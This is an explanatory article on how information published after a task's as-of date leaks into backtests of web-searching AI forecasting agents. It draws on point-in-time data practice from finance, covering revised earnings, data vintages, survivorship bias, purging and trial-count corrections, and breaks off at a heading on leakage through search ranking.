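# Keeping future information out of evaluations of tool-using AI agents

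## Why a training cutoff does not protect a test once the agent has tools

People who evaluate AI systems need questions whose answers the system has not already seen. A large language model learns from an enormous collection of text, and if that text contains a test's answers, a high score may reflect only memory. A model cannot have memorised events that happened after its training cutoff, the date when its training text ends, so evaluators often base tests on later elections, research papers, software bugs and share prices.

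Testing a model on events after its training cutoff works tolerably well if the model can draw only on its training. It works badly for an agent, meaning a model that can use tools such as a search engine, a browser or a code repository. By the time of the test, the events are on the web and the agent can look them up.

FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, uses the New York mayoral election of November 2025 as an example in its essay *Backtesting with LLMs*. The company's main model at the time, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, had a stated training cutoff of July 2025. With web access off, the model did not know who had won, so an evaluator could ask it after the election how likely Zohran Mamdani was to become mayor and still get a real forecast.

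Suppose the agent gets the same question again with the search engine switched on. As a sensible forecaster would, it opens Mamdani's Wikipedia article to find his background and the latest polls, and the article gives the result. The agent answers with a probability close to 1 and earns a nearly perfect score. The model, the question and the cutoff haven't changed, but the score now measures whether the agent can look up the result.

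### The argument from the cutoff

Written out, the reasoning behind these tests goes like this:

1. The model's training data ends at date C.
2. The answer first became public after C.
3. The agent has no other access to the answer.
4. So a correct answer shows ability.

*ECP-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models promote entertainment content, uses data that start on 1 January 2026. The latest training cutoff that any developer had disclosed for the tested models was December 2025, and so "no evaluated model could have memorized the evaluation content". This is sound as a claim about memory, provided the dates are right. Dating the answers correctly also takes care. *BioStudyBench* (2026), which tests agents on biomedical studies, includes only papers that first became public after June 2026. It dated each paper by its earliest appearance on a preprint server, on a journal's website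 or in print, and excluded 95 candidates that had earlier preprints.

A training cutoff protects a test only if the agent has no other access to the answer, and tools can provide that access. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) measured leakage in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*. They had three models forecast past events as if from an earlier reference date, then split each model's written reasoning into single factual claims. They estimated how far each claim moved the forecast, using Shapley values (a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors), and checked when the claim first became public. Their leakage rate is the share of total influence that comes from claims nobody could have known at the reference date. One set of 1,942 questions had resolved before every model's training cutoff, and another set of 827 resolved after every model's cutoff, so memory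 should have contributed no leakage in the second set.

| Leakage rate (%) | Qwen3.5-35B | Kimi-K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved before the cutoffs, no search | 5.2 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Resolved before the cutoffs, date-limited search | 13.1 | 8.9 | 4.7 |
| Resolved after the cutoffs, no search | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Resolved after the cutoffs, date-limited search | 16.7 | 17.0 | 18.5 |

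Without search, the cutoff kept the rate on later questions close to zero, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the remainder to invented claims that happened to carry a late date. With search, about a sixth of the influential reasoning rested on information from after the reference date, even though the search tool was supposed to return only older pages (search engines often misjudge how old a page's contents are). The measure covers only what a model writes down, so it misses later knowledge that the model uses without stating it. Comparison between the two sets of questions is also rough, because they come from different collections. But the last two rows use the same questions and models, and differ only in the search tool.

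### As-of dates and information sets

A task's as-of date, t0, is the past date at which the evaluator poses it. The information set, I(t0), is everything publicly available before t0, and the agent may use only that information. The set never shrinks as t0 moves later, so anything public in June is still in the set in July. The agent may also draw any conclusion from the set, such as inferring from public polls that a candidate will probably win.

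Lookahead leakage occurs when information that became available after t0 influences the agent's answer. That information can come from the model's training (memory leakage) or from search, browsing, files and other tools during the test (tool leakage).

A backtest is a test on past tasks with known outcomes, run as if on the as-of date. The term comes from finance, where an investor might check a rule such as "buy companies priced at less than ten times last year's earnings" against decades of prices. A live evaluation collects the answers before the outcome exists. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) call this the gold standard in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, but the results can take months or years, so developers who want to compare this week's model with last week's use backtests.

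Backtesting requires a forecaster that does not use knowledge of later events. A pricing formula has no such knowledge, but a human trader does. FutureSearch points out that nobody backtests human traders, because a trader cannot honestly say what they would have done in 2016 before the Brexit vote. Language models have a similar problem, and telling them to forget does not help much. *BioStudyBench* cites earlier findings that models told to respect a historical boundary still recall values they have memorised, so it uses papers from after the training cutoff.

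A sound backtest of an agent therefore requires that the model's training cutoff fall before t0 and that everything the tools return belong to I(t0). A cutoff between t0 and the outcome can still inflate the score. Suppose the as-of date is July, the model's training data runs to September, and the election is in November. The model cannot have memorised the winner, but it may know two months of polls and endorsements that no forecaster had in July.

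### When it happened, when it came out, when somebody saved it

Dates cause trouble because a single fact has several, including when the event happened (event time) and when the fact was published (publication time). Publication time determines what the agent may see. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) puts 287 yes-or-no questions to forecasting agents, all as of 1 July 2026. One question is whether the first estimate of British GDP growth for the second quarter will exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. The event time is April to June, but the Office for National Statistics publishes its estimate on 13 August, so on 1 July the figure is outside the agent's information set even though it describes the past.

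Capture time is the moment when somebody saves a copy. If a web crawler stored a news page on 30 June, the text in that copy was public by 30 June, and no later edit can change it. A live page that carries the date 30 June gives much weaker assurance, since its publisher may have rewritten it in September and left the date alone. (The GDP figure can change too, because statistics offices revise their estimates, a problem for which finance has its own databases.)

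### Scoring a forecast

Most work on AI forecasting uses the Brier score. For N questions, with p the forecast probability of "yes" and y equal to 1 if the answer turned out to be yes and 0 if it was no:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score only by reporting the probability they believe.

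Wang and colleagues also asked whether the Bank of Korea would hold its base rate at 2.50% on 16 July 2026. The bank raised it, so y is 0. Models without tools extrapolated from a long run of holds and put the probability of a hold between 0.60 and 0.83. With retrieval, no model put it above 0.30.

- A forecast of 0.83 scores (0.83 − 0)² = 0.69.
- A forecast of 0.60 scores 0.36.
- A forecast of 0.30 scores 0.09.

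The average of these is 0.38, a good deal worse than saying 50% every time.

The improvement in this case was legitimate, because it appeared even when the agents could search only an archive of pages saved before 1 July. There they found a split vote on the bank's committee, guidance from its governor and rising inflation. By itself, then, a better score after adding search neither indicates leakage nor rules it out. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave one model 93 questions from after its cutoff. It scored 0.244 without any documents, 0.242 with documents free of later information and 0.108 with documents that leaked strongly (lower is better). Someone who saw only the 0.108 would overrate the model's forecasting ability. The researchers had picked questions for which a search had returned at least one page that gave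 away the answer, so the gap shows how much leakage distorts a score where it occurs. The average distortion over all questions would be smaller.

### How far to trust a stated cutoff

So far we have treated C as a known date, but it is often a guess. Anthropic's product page *Claude Haiku 4.5* lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff" of February 2025, a "training data cutoff" of July 2025 and a release in October 2025. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* explains that the "reliable" date is the one through which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". That date helps customers judge whether to trust an answer, but the model may also know about later events. The comparison table on both pages shows only the reliable date. An evaluator who copies February 2025 from the table and tests Haiku on events from that spring may well be using events covered in its training data.

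Paleka and colleagues point out that developers publish cutoffs to warn users about stale answers, not to separate training data from test data. A stated cutoff may also cover only the main phase of training and leave out the human feedback that developers collect later. Their best-known example is a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in August 2024 with a stated cutoff of October 2023. Asked when President Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, the model replied that it had no information about such a meeting. The researchers then added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation, giving its cutoff as November 2023. The model then gave the correct date, 15 November. Officials had not announced that date until 8 November, after the original stated cutoff. Paleka and colleagues doubt their own example because the press was already discussing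 a possible visit in October, so the model could have guessed the most likely day.

Their other example involves no training. The system prompt of Anthropic's Claude app reportedly included the news that Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, quotes a similar passage from the system prompt of Claude Opus 5, about export controls that the US government imposed and lifted in June 2026, after the model's cutoff. Anthropic's *System prompts* notes that updates to these prompts do not reach customers who connect through the company's programming interface, so an evaluator can avoid the problem by testing there. Other software wrapped around a model can also add context. For example, one of the programs that Wang and colleagues used passed the date of the run to the model.

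Some developers state no cutoff. *MADE* (2026), a benchmark of reports about faulty medical devices, found no official date for DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 or Kimi K2. Another model had gone through late training on data released in July 2025, after the test period ended. Even where a date exists, sources report it differently. *MADE* gives June 2024 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, while Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, give July 2024. FutureSearch's essay gives Claude 4.5 Sonnet's cutoff as July 2025 in one paragraph and June in another.

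An evaluator could try to measure the cutoff instead. Pęzik and colleagues asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for the dates at which accuracy fell sharply. For xAI's Grok-4, the drop came in late 2024, consistent with the company's stated cutoff of November 2024, although the model gave November 2023 when asked. For gpt-oss-120b, the drop came in September 2023, ten months before the stated cutoff, and the model gave September 2021. Asking the model evidently doesn't work reliably. The measured drop is more informative, but it marks where the model's knowledge becomes sparse, and the model could still know a few later facts that barely change its average accuracy. *Dated Data* (2024) found that the effective cutoff also varies within a single model from one source of text to another, partly because new web crawls contain many old pages.

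Another approach is to check whether models remember the answers to a particular test. *FutureBench* (2026) asks each model every question without supporting text and records which ones it can already answer. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) had models estimate how often various AI agents succeed on a set of hacking tasks whose early results might have been in the training data. GPT-5.1 was off by an average of 18.9 percentage points when asked to recall the success rates with no other information, but by only 4.5 points when it also had descriptions and other agents' results to reason from. Recitation therefore cannot explain its accuracy.

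A model's release date is the safest upper limit on how recent its training data can be. Outsiders cannot inspect the data to check a developer's stated cutoff, but anyone can observe when a model came out, and fixed weights (the numbers a model learns in training) cannot contain text that nobody had written yet. Paleka and colleagues call the release date a strict upper bound, apart from system prompts. This bound is almost certain to hold for a model whose weights anyone can download. If the model runs only on its developer's servers, the evaluator depends on the developer not to retrain it quietly under the same name. FutureSearch raises that possibility but has never seen it happen in its own tests. Requesting a fixed, dated version of the model reduces the risk.

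Using only events after a model's release leaves few to test on, since a model that came out last month has only a month of them. Paleka and colleagues suggest a compromise, a buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff, but this adds few events when developers release models soon after training ends. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, has a cutoff of June 2026 and came out on 1 September. Many evaluators accept the risk of leakage. Most of the models that Wang and colleagues tested came out after the study's as-of date of 1 July 2026, several of the cutoffs are their own estimates, and Claude Opus 5.5, with a stated cutoff of June, had no buffer. They defend this by pointing out that without tools the best model reached a Brier score of only about 0.20, against 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. That is good evidence against wholesale memorisation, but rather weak evidence about whether a model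 had memorised the answer to any single question.

### The objection that search is a skill

Being careful about C does not stop the agent from finding the answer with a search engine. That may not be a fault in the agent, since users want agents to look things up, and an analyst who refused to read a newspaper would be a bad analyst.

Whether later information counts as leakage depends on what the score is supposed to measure. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is "intended to measure" and how the evaluator has implemented it. This gap can distort the score even when the agent has no bad intent. The agent that opened Mamdani's Wikipedia page, for example, was doing ordinary background research.

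Suppose an evaluator tests web research by asking in December 2025 who won the mayoral election. An agent that reads the article and reports the winner has passed, and nothing has leaked. But the same answer is worthless as evidence of forecasting skill, because users will ask a forecasting agent about elections that have not happened yet, when no article can give the result. Similarly, a repair agent that copies a bug's later fix from the project's repository has shown only that it can find existing fixes. If a benchmark's makers never say which ability they are testing, it is hard to argue that using later information invalidates the score.

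The objection is also right that research is part of forecasting skill. Retrieval improved the Brier score of all eight models that Wang and colleagues tested, in every setting. The gain correlated strongly with the number of pages a model read per question (a rank correlation of 0.83) and only weakly with how well the model forecast without tools (0.24). Eight models is a small sample, but a test that banned search would clearly miss much of what makes one forecasting agent better than another. The agent should be free to search without limit through everything that was public before the as-of date, and the difficult part is building a search tool that returns nothing later.

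## How finance records what was known on a given day

Long before anyone tested AI agents, finance researchers needed a way to look up only what was public on a past day. The investor described earlier buys companies priced at less than ten times last year's earnings. The obvious backtest divides each company's share price on 31 December by its earnings per share for the year ending that day, and selects those with a ratio below ten. Nobody could have followed that rule, because on 31 December the company has not yet added up its earnings. It publishes them weeks or months later, and may restate them, or issue a corrected figure, years after that.

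The backtest can therefore go wrong by using a figure before it was published, or by using a corrected figure when investors had only the original. A point-in-time database prevents both errors. S&P Capital IQ's *Point-In-Time vs. Lagged Fundamentals* (2015) defines point-in-time data as data that show when information became known and exactly what people knew then. An ordinary file has one figure per company and year, and doesn't record either of these.

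### A table with two dates

Take an invented company, Alder, which overstated its 2023 earnings and corrected them the following November. A point-in-time table keeps both versions.

| Year ending | Earnings per share | Became known |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2022 | $3.10 | 9 February 2023 |
| 31 December 2023 | $4.00 | 15 February 2024 |
| 31 December 2023 | $2.50 | 12 November 2024 |
| 31 December 2024 | $2.80 | 20 February 2025 |

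The first column gives the period that the figure describes and the last gives its publication time. A short database query then returns the latest annual earnings as an investor knew them at t0:

```
SELECT earnings_per_share
FROM alder
WHERE became_known < t0
ORDER BY year_ending DESC, became_known DESC
LIMIT 1
```

The WHERE line discards every row that became known on or after the as-of date. The ORDER BY line puts the most recent year first and, within a year, the most recent version first. The last line keeps only the top row. (The sign is "<" and not "≤" because companies often publish after the stock market closes, too late for anyone trading that day.)

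With some invented share prices, the investor's rule gives these decisions:

| As-of date | Share price | Earnings the query returns | Price ÷ earnings | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2023 | $36 | $3.10 | 11.6 | Don't buy |
| 31 March 2024 | $38 | $4.00 | 9.5 | Buy |
| 31 December 2024 | $30 | $2.50 | 12.0 | Don't buy |

Running the same backtest on an ordinary file makes the rule look better than it was, whether the researcher downloaded the file before or after the correction. A file downloaded in the summer of 2024 shows $4.00 for 2023, so the backtest buys on 31 December 2023 at nine times earnings, more than six weeks before the good news came out. A file downloaded in 2025 shows $2.50, so the backtest does not buy in March 2024, although anyone really following the rule would have bought then and would have owned the shares when Alder admitted its mistake.

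Enron is a famous example of the second error. The energy company drastically changed its reported earnings for 1998 to 2001 after the fact, and Paleka and colleagues note that many data repositories no longer hold the original numbers. A backtest using such a repository would show its simulated investor earnings that were corrected only after the fraud investigation. Preventing this takes discipline, because the database's maintainers have to add a new row for each revision and never overwrite old ones.

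### How much it matters

The early evidence came from Compustat, a standard source of American companies' accounts. In *Sample-Dependent Results Using Accounting and Market Data*, Banz and Breen (1986) formed one set of portfolios from the standard Compustat file and another from accounting data collected as they appeared. The two sets earned significantly different returns, and a test of one hypothesis about accounts and share prices led to different conclusions depending on the file. The standard file could mislead by including figures before they were available and by including companies selected with hindsight. The comparison file had neither fault, so the results show their combined effect.

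Records of what somebody said on a particular day can change later, even though there is no obvious reason to revise them, as there is with a company's accounts. *Rewriting History* (Ljungqvist, Malloy and Marston, 2009) examined I/B/E/S, a database of the advice that brokers' analysts give on shares (strong buy, buy, hold and so on). It compared seven copies of the full history, obtained between 2000 and 2007, each with the next over the years that both covered. Between 1.6% and 21.7% of the records differed. The 2004 copy fared worst, with 97,582 of its 450,225 records changed by December 2005, including 92,244 that had disappeared.

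The records changed without anyone intending to falsify them. Thomson Financial, which owned the database, told Ljungqvist and colleagues that most of the disappearances came from a table that translated each broker's wording into a five-point scale. A clerk who came across the new phrase "mkt. performer" might type it over the existing entry for "market perform". The next time Thomson built the file, every old recommendation with the earlier wording failed to translate and dropped out. In September 2001, all 1,716 of one broker's "market perform" recommendations disappeared from the database, and they returned fourteen months later. Other changes occurred because brokers adopted a simpler scale and asked Thomson to restate their past recommendations to match it.

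To measure the effect of the errors, the researchers took the 2007 copy, which Thomson had cleaned up in response to their inquiries, and reversed the brokers' retroactive changes. In this version, shares rose by an average of 3.02% over the three days around an upgrade, compared with 2.30% in the 2004 copy for the same years. The faulty copies overstated other results. For example, the 2002 copy exaggerated by a fifth how consistently good analysts stayed good. The three findings that the researchers tested generally kept their direction, but a trader also needs to know the size of an effect to decide whether a strategy would cover its costs.

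They advised colleagues to stop reusing old downloads of I/B/E/S data. An old download preserves what an I/B/E/S subscriber could see, including clerical errors, but the broker's own clients had seen the real recommendation on the day it was issued. A backtest therefore has to specify whose knowledge it is reconstructing.

Rewriting past data can also be nearly harmless. Much of academic finance relies on share returns from the Center for Research in Security Prices (CRSP). In January 2025 CRSP stopped updating its old file, leaving researchers with a newer one that calculates monthly returns differently, mainly by assuming that investors reinvest a dividend on the day the share first trades without it instead of at the end of the month. Schwarz, Walter and Weiss (2026), in *Rewriting CRSP's History*, found that the switch changed 9.62% of all monthly returns by more than a basis point (a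 hundredth of a percentage point). They then ranked shares by 68 characteristics, in thousands of variations, and compared the returns of high-ranked and low-ranked shares. The switch changed the average gap by about a third of a basis point a month and moved only about one result in two hundred across the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The two cases differ in how the changes relate to the results under test. CRSP's changes had no persistent direction, so they cancelled out over decades. The changes to I/B/E/S clustered by broker, by the analyst's reputation and by how far a recommendation departed from the consensus, all of which researchers use in their tests. Web pages pose the same problem as I/B/E/S, since editors rewrite the page about an election because of its result.

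### Vintages of economic statistics

Governments revise economic statistics as a matter of routine. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes its first estimate of a quarter's gross domestic product about a month after the quarter ends, with projections where data are still missing. It revises the estimate as tax records and census results arrive, and roughly every five years it changes definitions or methods as well. Croushore and Stark (2000), in *A Funny Thing Happened on the Way to the Data Bank*, call each dated state of the data a vintage. They follow the annualised growth of American output in the first quarter of 1977 through its vintages:

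| As published in | Growth in the first quarter of 1977 |
|---|---|
| May 1977 | 5.2% |
| August 1977 | 7.5% |
| August 1978 | 7.3% |
| August 1979 | 8.9% |
| Late 1980 | 9.6% |
| August 1982 | 8.9% |
| February 1986 | 5.6% |
| Late 1991 | 6.0% |
| February 1996 | 5.3% |
| May 1997 | 4.9% |
| Early 2000 | 5.0% |

This has the same form as Alder's table, with eleven rows for a single period. An economist checking in 1981 how fast the economy had grown in early 1977 would have found 9.6%, nearly double the figure in the file from 2000.

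The two economists worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, which spent seven years assembling such vintages for 23 variables, one set for every quarter from November 1965. For most of the period, assistants typed in the numbers from old printed publications. Sometimes it was unclear when a figure had been released, so the team left it out of the vintages until it was sure the public had it. The resulting *Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists* is still online. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis runs a broader archive, ALFRED, of past vintages of the series in its public database. ALFRED records the first and last day each value was current, so a user can request a whole series as it stood on a chosen day.

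Croushore and Stark also tested whether the data vintage changes forecasts. They took a simple model that predicts output growth over the next year from past growth, and ran it twice for the same dates, once on the data available at the time and once on the data as it stood around 2000. For May 1975, the first run predicted that output would fall by 3.0%, a severe recession, while the second predicted that it would grow by 1.3%. A larger model with seven variables was much less sensitive to the vintage. Its two sets of forecasts mostly agreed, although they differed by two percentage points at one date in 1976 (9.9% against 7.9%). An evaluator therefore cannot estimate the size of the error from the data revisions alone, because it also depends on the forecasting model.

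Revised data also make comparisons between forecasting methods and people unfair. In early October 1992, American policymakers worried that the recovery was stalling. Their figures showed growth of 2.9% in the first quarter and 1.5% in the second, but the data available in 2000 show 4.3% and 4.0% for those quarters. A method that indicates a healthy economy when given the later figures has not outperformed the policymakers, because they did not have those figures.

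### Late accounts and missing companies

Researchers without a point-in-time file can fall back on a reporting lag, a fixed wait before the backtest may use a figure. The best-known version comes from *The Cross-Section of Expected Stock Returns* (Fama and French, 1992), a study of which company characteristics go with high share returns. Fama and French matched accounts for any financial year ending in one calendar year with returns from July of the next year to the following June. For example, they used accounts for the year to 31 December 1988 from July 1989 to June 1990.

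Earlier studies often waited only three months after a company's year-end before using its accounts, because American law gave companies 90 days to file their annual reports. Fama and French point out that an average of 19.8% of companies missed this deadline. Of the companies that met it and had a December year-end, more than 40% filed on 31 March, and the public could not read their reports until April. A backtest that bought shares on 1 April 1989 would have used many accounts that investors had not yet seen.

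A lag is easy to apply and check, but it only accounts for late publication. The figure that becomes usable in July 1989 may be a correction made in 1991. A lag also discards information that investors had. Under the Fama–French rule, the accounts of a company whose year ended in January 1988 also can't be used until July 1989, when they are seventeen months old.

Backtests can also go wrong by leaving out companies that no longer exist. The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, so a backtest that buys bank shares in January 2008 should be able to buy Lehman. If the researcher starts from a list of banks that trade today, Lehman isn't on it, and the losses from buying banks in early 2008 look smaller than they were. This error is called survivorship bias. To avoid it, researchers draw the sample from the companies that existed at the as-of date, whether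 or not they survived.

The bias can enter through the database even if the researcher is careful. Fama and French started their accounting data in 1962 partly because Compustat's earlier records lean towards large companies that had done well. *A Spline Analysis of the Small Firm Effect* describes a related problem that Kothari, Shanken and Sloan documented in 1995. Compustat tended to add the past accounts of small companies that had since become extreme winners. Suppose it added such a company in 1980, together with its accounts for 1975. Those accounts may be correct and have the right publication date, so the query for Alder would include them, but the company's presence in the file reveals its later success. To prevent this, the table needs a third date, the capture time, which is the day the database began to cover the company.

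Including the failed companies does not help much if their last and worst returns are missing. Shumway showed in 1997 that CRSP's data often lacked the final returns of shares that left the exchange. Researchers commonly fill these gaps with an assumed loss of 30%, and Schwarz and colleagues report that the new file still needs such a correction.

### Purging and embargo

The investment rule so far has been fixed in advance, but many trading models learn from past examples, which creates another way for later information to get in. The quantitative investor Marcos López de Prado describes two safeguards in his textbook *Advances in Financial Machine Learning* (2018).

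Suppose a model predicts each share's return over the coming month. A researcher tests it on predictions dated June 2024 and trains it on the other months of 2023 and 2024, including later ones. (Historical data is limited, so researchers test on each month in turn to use all of it.) The outcomes of the June predictions run to the end of July.

The answer to a training example dated 15 May is the return from 15 May to 15 June. The model learns from it how shares moved in the first half of June, which is part of what it is tested on. Purging removes every training example whose outcome period overlaps the test's, which here means those dated from May to July.

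Purging keeps an example dated 5 August, because its outcome lies in August and early September. But its inputs may include the share's return over the previous month, so the model can still pick up what happened in July. An embargo also removes examples from a set period after the test's outcomes end. A one-month embargo removes the August examples, and the researcher trains on everything up to April 2024 and from September onwards.

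People who train AI forecasters on past questions face the same overlap. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a model that is trained on who won an election and then asked who will win the primaries. The election winner almost certainly won a primary first, so the training example reveals the answer even though the two questions have different wording and resolution dates.

### Why picking the best version also uses the future

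Suppose a developer follows all of these rules, backtests 20 versions of a strategy and keeps the best. Each run uses only information available on its as-of date, but the developer chooses among them using results that nobody could have known on that date. If the versions differ only by luck, the winner's score reflects only how well it happened to suit those particular events.

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, calculated how large this effect is. Their measure of success is the Sharpe ratio, a strategy's average return above that of a safe asset, divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. Let N versions have the same true score μ, let each measured score vary around it with standard deviation σ, and assume that the errors are independent and normally distributed. The highest measured score is then, on average, about

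E[max] ≈ μ + σ × [(1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))]

Here γ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, about 0.5772, and e is about 2.718. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. With N = 20:

- Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/20) = Φ⁻¹(0.95) = 1.645
- Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(20 × 2.718)) = Φ⁻¹(0.9816) = 2.088
- 0.4228 × 1.645 + 0.5772 × 2.088 = 1.90

The best of 20 equally good versions will look about 1.9 standard deviations better than it is. (The exact figure is 1.87, and the approximation improves as N grows.)

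Suppose the 20 are versions of a forecasting agent that differ in the wording of their instructions, and each would have a Brier score of 0.20 in the long run. Suppose also that the squared error varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.20. On a backtest of 200 questions, a version's average score then has a standard deviation of 0.20/√200, or 0.014. Lower Brier scores are better, so the winner should score about 1.90 standard deviations below 0.20, which is 0.20 − 1.90 × 0.014 = 0.173. The developer would report an improvement from 0.20 to 0.173, but the agent would still average 0.20 on new questions.

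This overstates the problem for most real agents, because the 20 versions answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong. If the scores of every pair of versions have a correlation of 0.8, the expected gain from luck is multiplied by √(1 − 0.8), and the best version should score about 0.188. Bailey and colleagues likewise call their assumption of independence conservative, and suggest estimating how many independent trials a set of related trials is equivalent to. A spurious gain of 0.012 could still easily determine which of two agents a developer releases.

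More data reduce the effect of luck, but slowly. Bailey and colleagues calculate that with five years of daily or monthly returns, a researcher who tries more than 45 independent versions of a strategy is almost certain to find one with a respectable-looking annual Sharpe ratio of 1, even if all of them are worthless. For the forecasting agent, keeping the expected gain from luck below 0.01 for the best of 20 independent versions would take about 1,450 questions, and few sets of forecasting questions are that long.

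*The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) builds on this formula to correct a reported result for the number of trials behind it and for returns that don't follow a normal distribution. In effect, the winning strategy has to beat the score that the luckiest of N worthless strategies would reach, rather than just zero. *Backtesting* (Harvey and Liu, 2013) proposes reducing the reported ratio by a "haircut" that depends on the number of tests. Both corrections need an accurate count of trials, and Bailey and colleagues complain that analysts rarely report one. The count is just as hard to get for an agent, because its developer may have changed a prompt forty times over a few weeks without thinking of the changes as forty trials.

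Holding back part of the data for a final test doesn't fully solve this either, since a researcher who has the whole history may have looked at the held-back part or may remember what happened. Bailey and colleagues praise one exception, which was equivalent to a live evaluation in AI. Leinweber and Sisk presented a strategy at a conference and announced that they would publish its results six months later, on prices that did not yet exist.

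### What carries over to agents

Most of these rules have a direct counterpart when an evaluator tests an agent on past tasks.

| Rule in finance | Counterpart in agent evaluation |
|---|---|
| Store the date on which each value became known | Store each page or file with the date by which it was certainly public |
| Keep every vintage and never overwrite | Keep the copy of a page from before the as-of date, even if a newer one exists |
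| Wait out a reporting lag | Leave a margin before the as-of date when publication dates are uncertain, and drop doubtful documents |
| Keep failed companies in the sample | Draw tasks from a list made at the as-of date, including projects and companies that later came to nothing |
| Purge overlapping training examples | Remove training questions whose outcomes bear on the test questions |
| Impose an embargo around the test period | Leave a gap between the model's training cutoff and the first as-of date |
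| Correct for the number of trials | Log every version tried, and score the chosen one on questions that played no part in the choice |

The embargo is the finance practice that carries over least closely to agents. In finance, it excludes training data from after the test period. An agent evaluation instead leaves a gap before the test period, in case the model's stated training cutoff is wrong.

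When an agent's task uses structured data, the evaluator can often use finance's databases unchanged. An agent that trades shares can get company earnings from a point-in-time file, and one that forecasts inflation can get past inflation figures from ALFRED. These databases are not enough once the agent has a web browser, because it can then look up later information.

A price history has a fixed set of fields, such as the price, dividend and volume for each share and day, so it's possible to check every column for leaks. The web has no fixed set of places to check. An election result may appear in a candidate's biography, in a sidebar beside an old article or in a reader's comment on a recipe. One page can also mix facts that became public years apart, so no single date is right for the whole page.

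A single leak also distorts a backtest less than it distorts an agent's result on a question. One restated figure in a backtest of 3,000 companies shifts the average slightly, but a page that names the winner gives the agent the answer.

Finance researchers can also usually find out what changed in their data. The Philadelphia economists had printed volumes to copy from, and Ljungqvist and colleagues had seven downloads to compare. Most websites overwrite their pages without keeping a public log, though Wikipedia stores every revision of its articles. Web archives save copies, but only of the pages that their crawlers happened to visit. If Alder's table has no 2023 earnings dated before 31 December 2023, Alder had not published any before that day, but a page with no archived copy from before then may already have been public for years.

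The query for Alder needs a column recording when each value became known. The web has no such column, so a search engine with an option to return only pages from before a certain day has to estimate those dates.

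## Web search limited to pages before a given date

A date filter is the simplest way to try to keep later information out of a web search. For example, adding "before:2021-11-18" to a Google search should exclude every page from that day onwards. El Lahib and colleagues note that most backtests of forecasters that can search the web rely on such a filter or on the publication dates listed on pages.

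The search engine estimates a date for each page, discards pages dated after the chosen day and ranks the rest. When the agent opens a result, it gets the page as it is today, including any edits made after that day. In Alder's table, this is like a query whose WHERE line checks an estimated date for when the row became known, but which returns the newest version of the row.

### Which date the filter uses

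Google's help page describes the `before:` operator as finding documents "last updated before a particular date", but few pages carry a reliable record of their updates. According to Google's guidance for website owners, the date beside a search result is an estimate of when the page was published or significantly updated, based on several factors, including dates the owners supply. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google before* (2025) reports that Danny Sullivan, Google's public liaison for search, wrote that the operator was still in beta six years after its launch. He explained that site owners have no standard way to mark dates, and that some give no date or don't indicate when they have changed an older page.

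Search services sold to developers of AI agents have the same problem. Tavily filters by "publish date or last updated date", and Exa uses a page's HTML to estimate when the page was created.

Even with accurate dates, a search filter mishandles pages that change over time. Suppose the as-of date is in 2021 and a page first appeared in 2017 but has grown every few months since. A filter on publication date returns the page with all its later additions, including those made after 2021. Filtering by last update excludes the page, although a forecaster in 2021 could have read an earlier version. To return that version, the search tool needs a copy saved in 2021.

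Valyu, another search service, warns in its documentation that filtering by publication date is not the same as asking what was knowable at a past moment. It offers a historical setting that searches saved copies of pages. By default, this setting uses the live web when there is no copy from the right period, so an evaluator has to choose the stricter option to prevent this.

### How later information gets through

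El Lahib and colleagues tested date filters on questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site, using the day each question opened as the as-of date. One question, opened on 11 November 2021, asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental ballistic missile before 2024. Google's filter returned a database of North Korean missile launches, which a careful forecaster would want to open. The database first appeared in 2017, but its maintainers had kept adding launches up to 2023, so it contained the answer.

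For the same question, the filter returned a 2016 article about nuclear deterrence in East Asia. The date was accurate and the article itself contained nothing from after 2021, but a box of related articles on the page included a snippet about a missile launch in December 2023.

Sometimes the date on the page is wrong. Another question, opened on 18 November 2021, was whether any new state would join NATO before 2024. The filter returned a page marked as last updated in 2020 that mentioned Finland joining in 2023, along with other facts from 2024. Its address belongs to a tracker of candidates in the 2020 American presidential election, where few people would look for such a leak. Paleka and colleagues found a similar error when they limited a search for Nihon Hidankyo to January–September 2024. The Japanese organisation won the Nobel Peace Prize that October, but one result dated 14 January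 2024 mentioned the prize.

A page can also reveal the answer by what it leaves out. For an October 2021 question on whether the United States and Iran would go to war by 2024, the date-filtered search returned a detailed CNN timeline of their conflict from 1951 to 2025. The timeline mentioned no war, so a reader could reasonably infer that none had broken out. A simple check would have caught this leak because the page's URL includes "2025/06", but such leaks are generally hard to find because no sentence states the answer.

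### Leakage through the ranking

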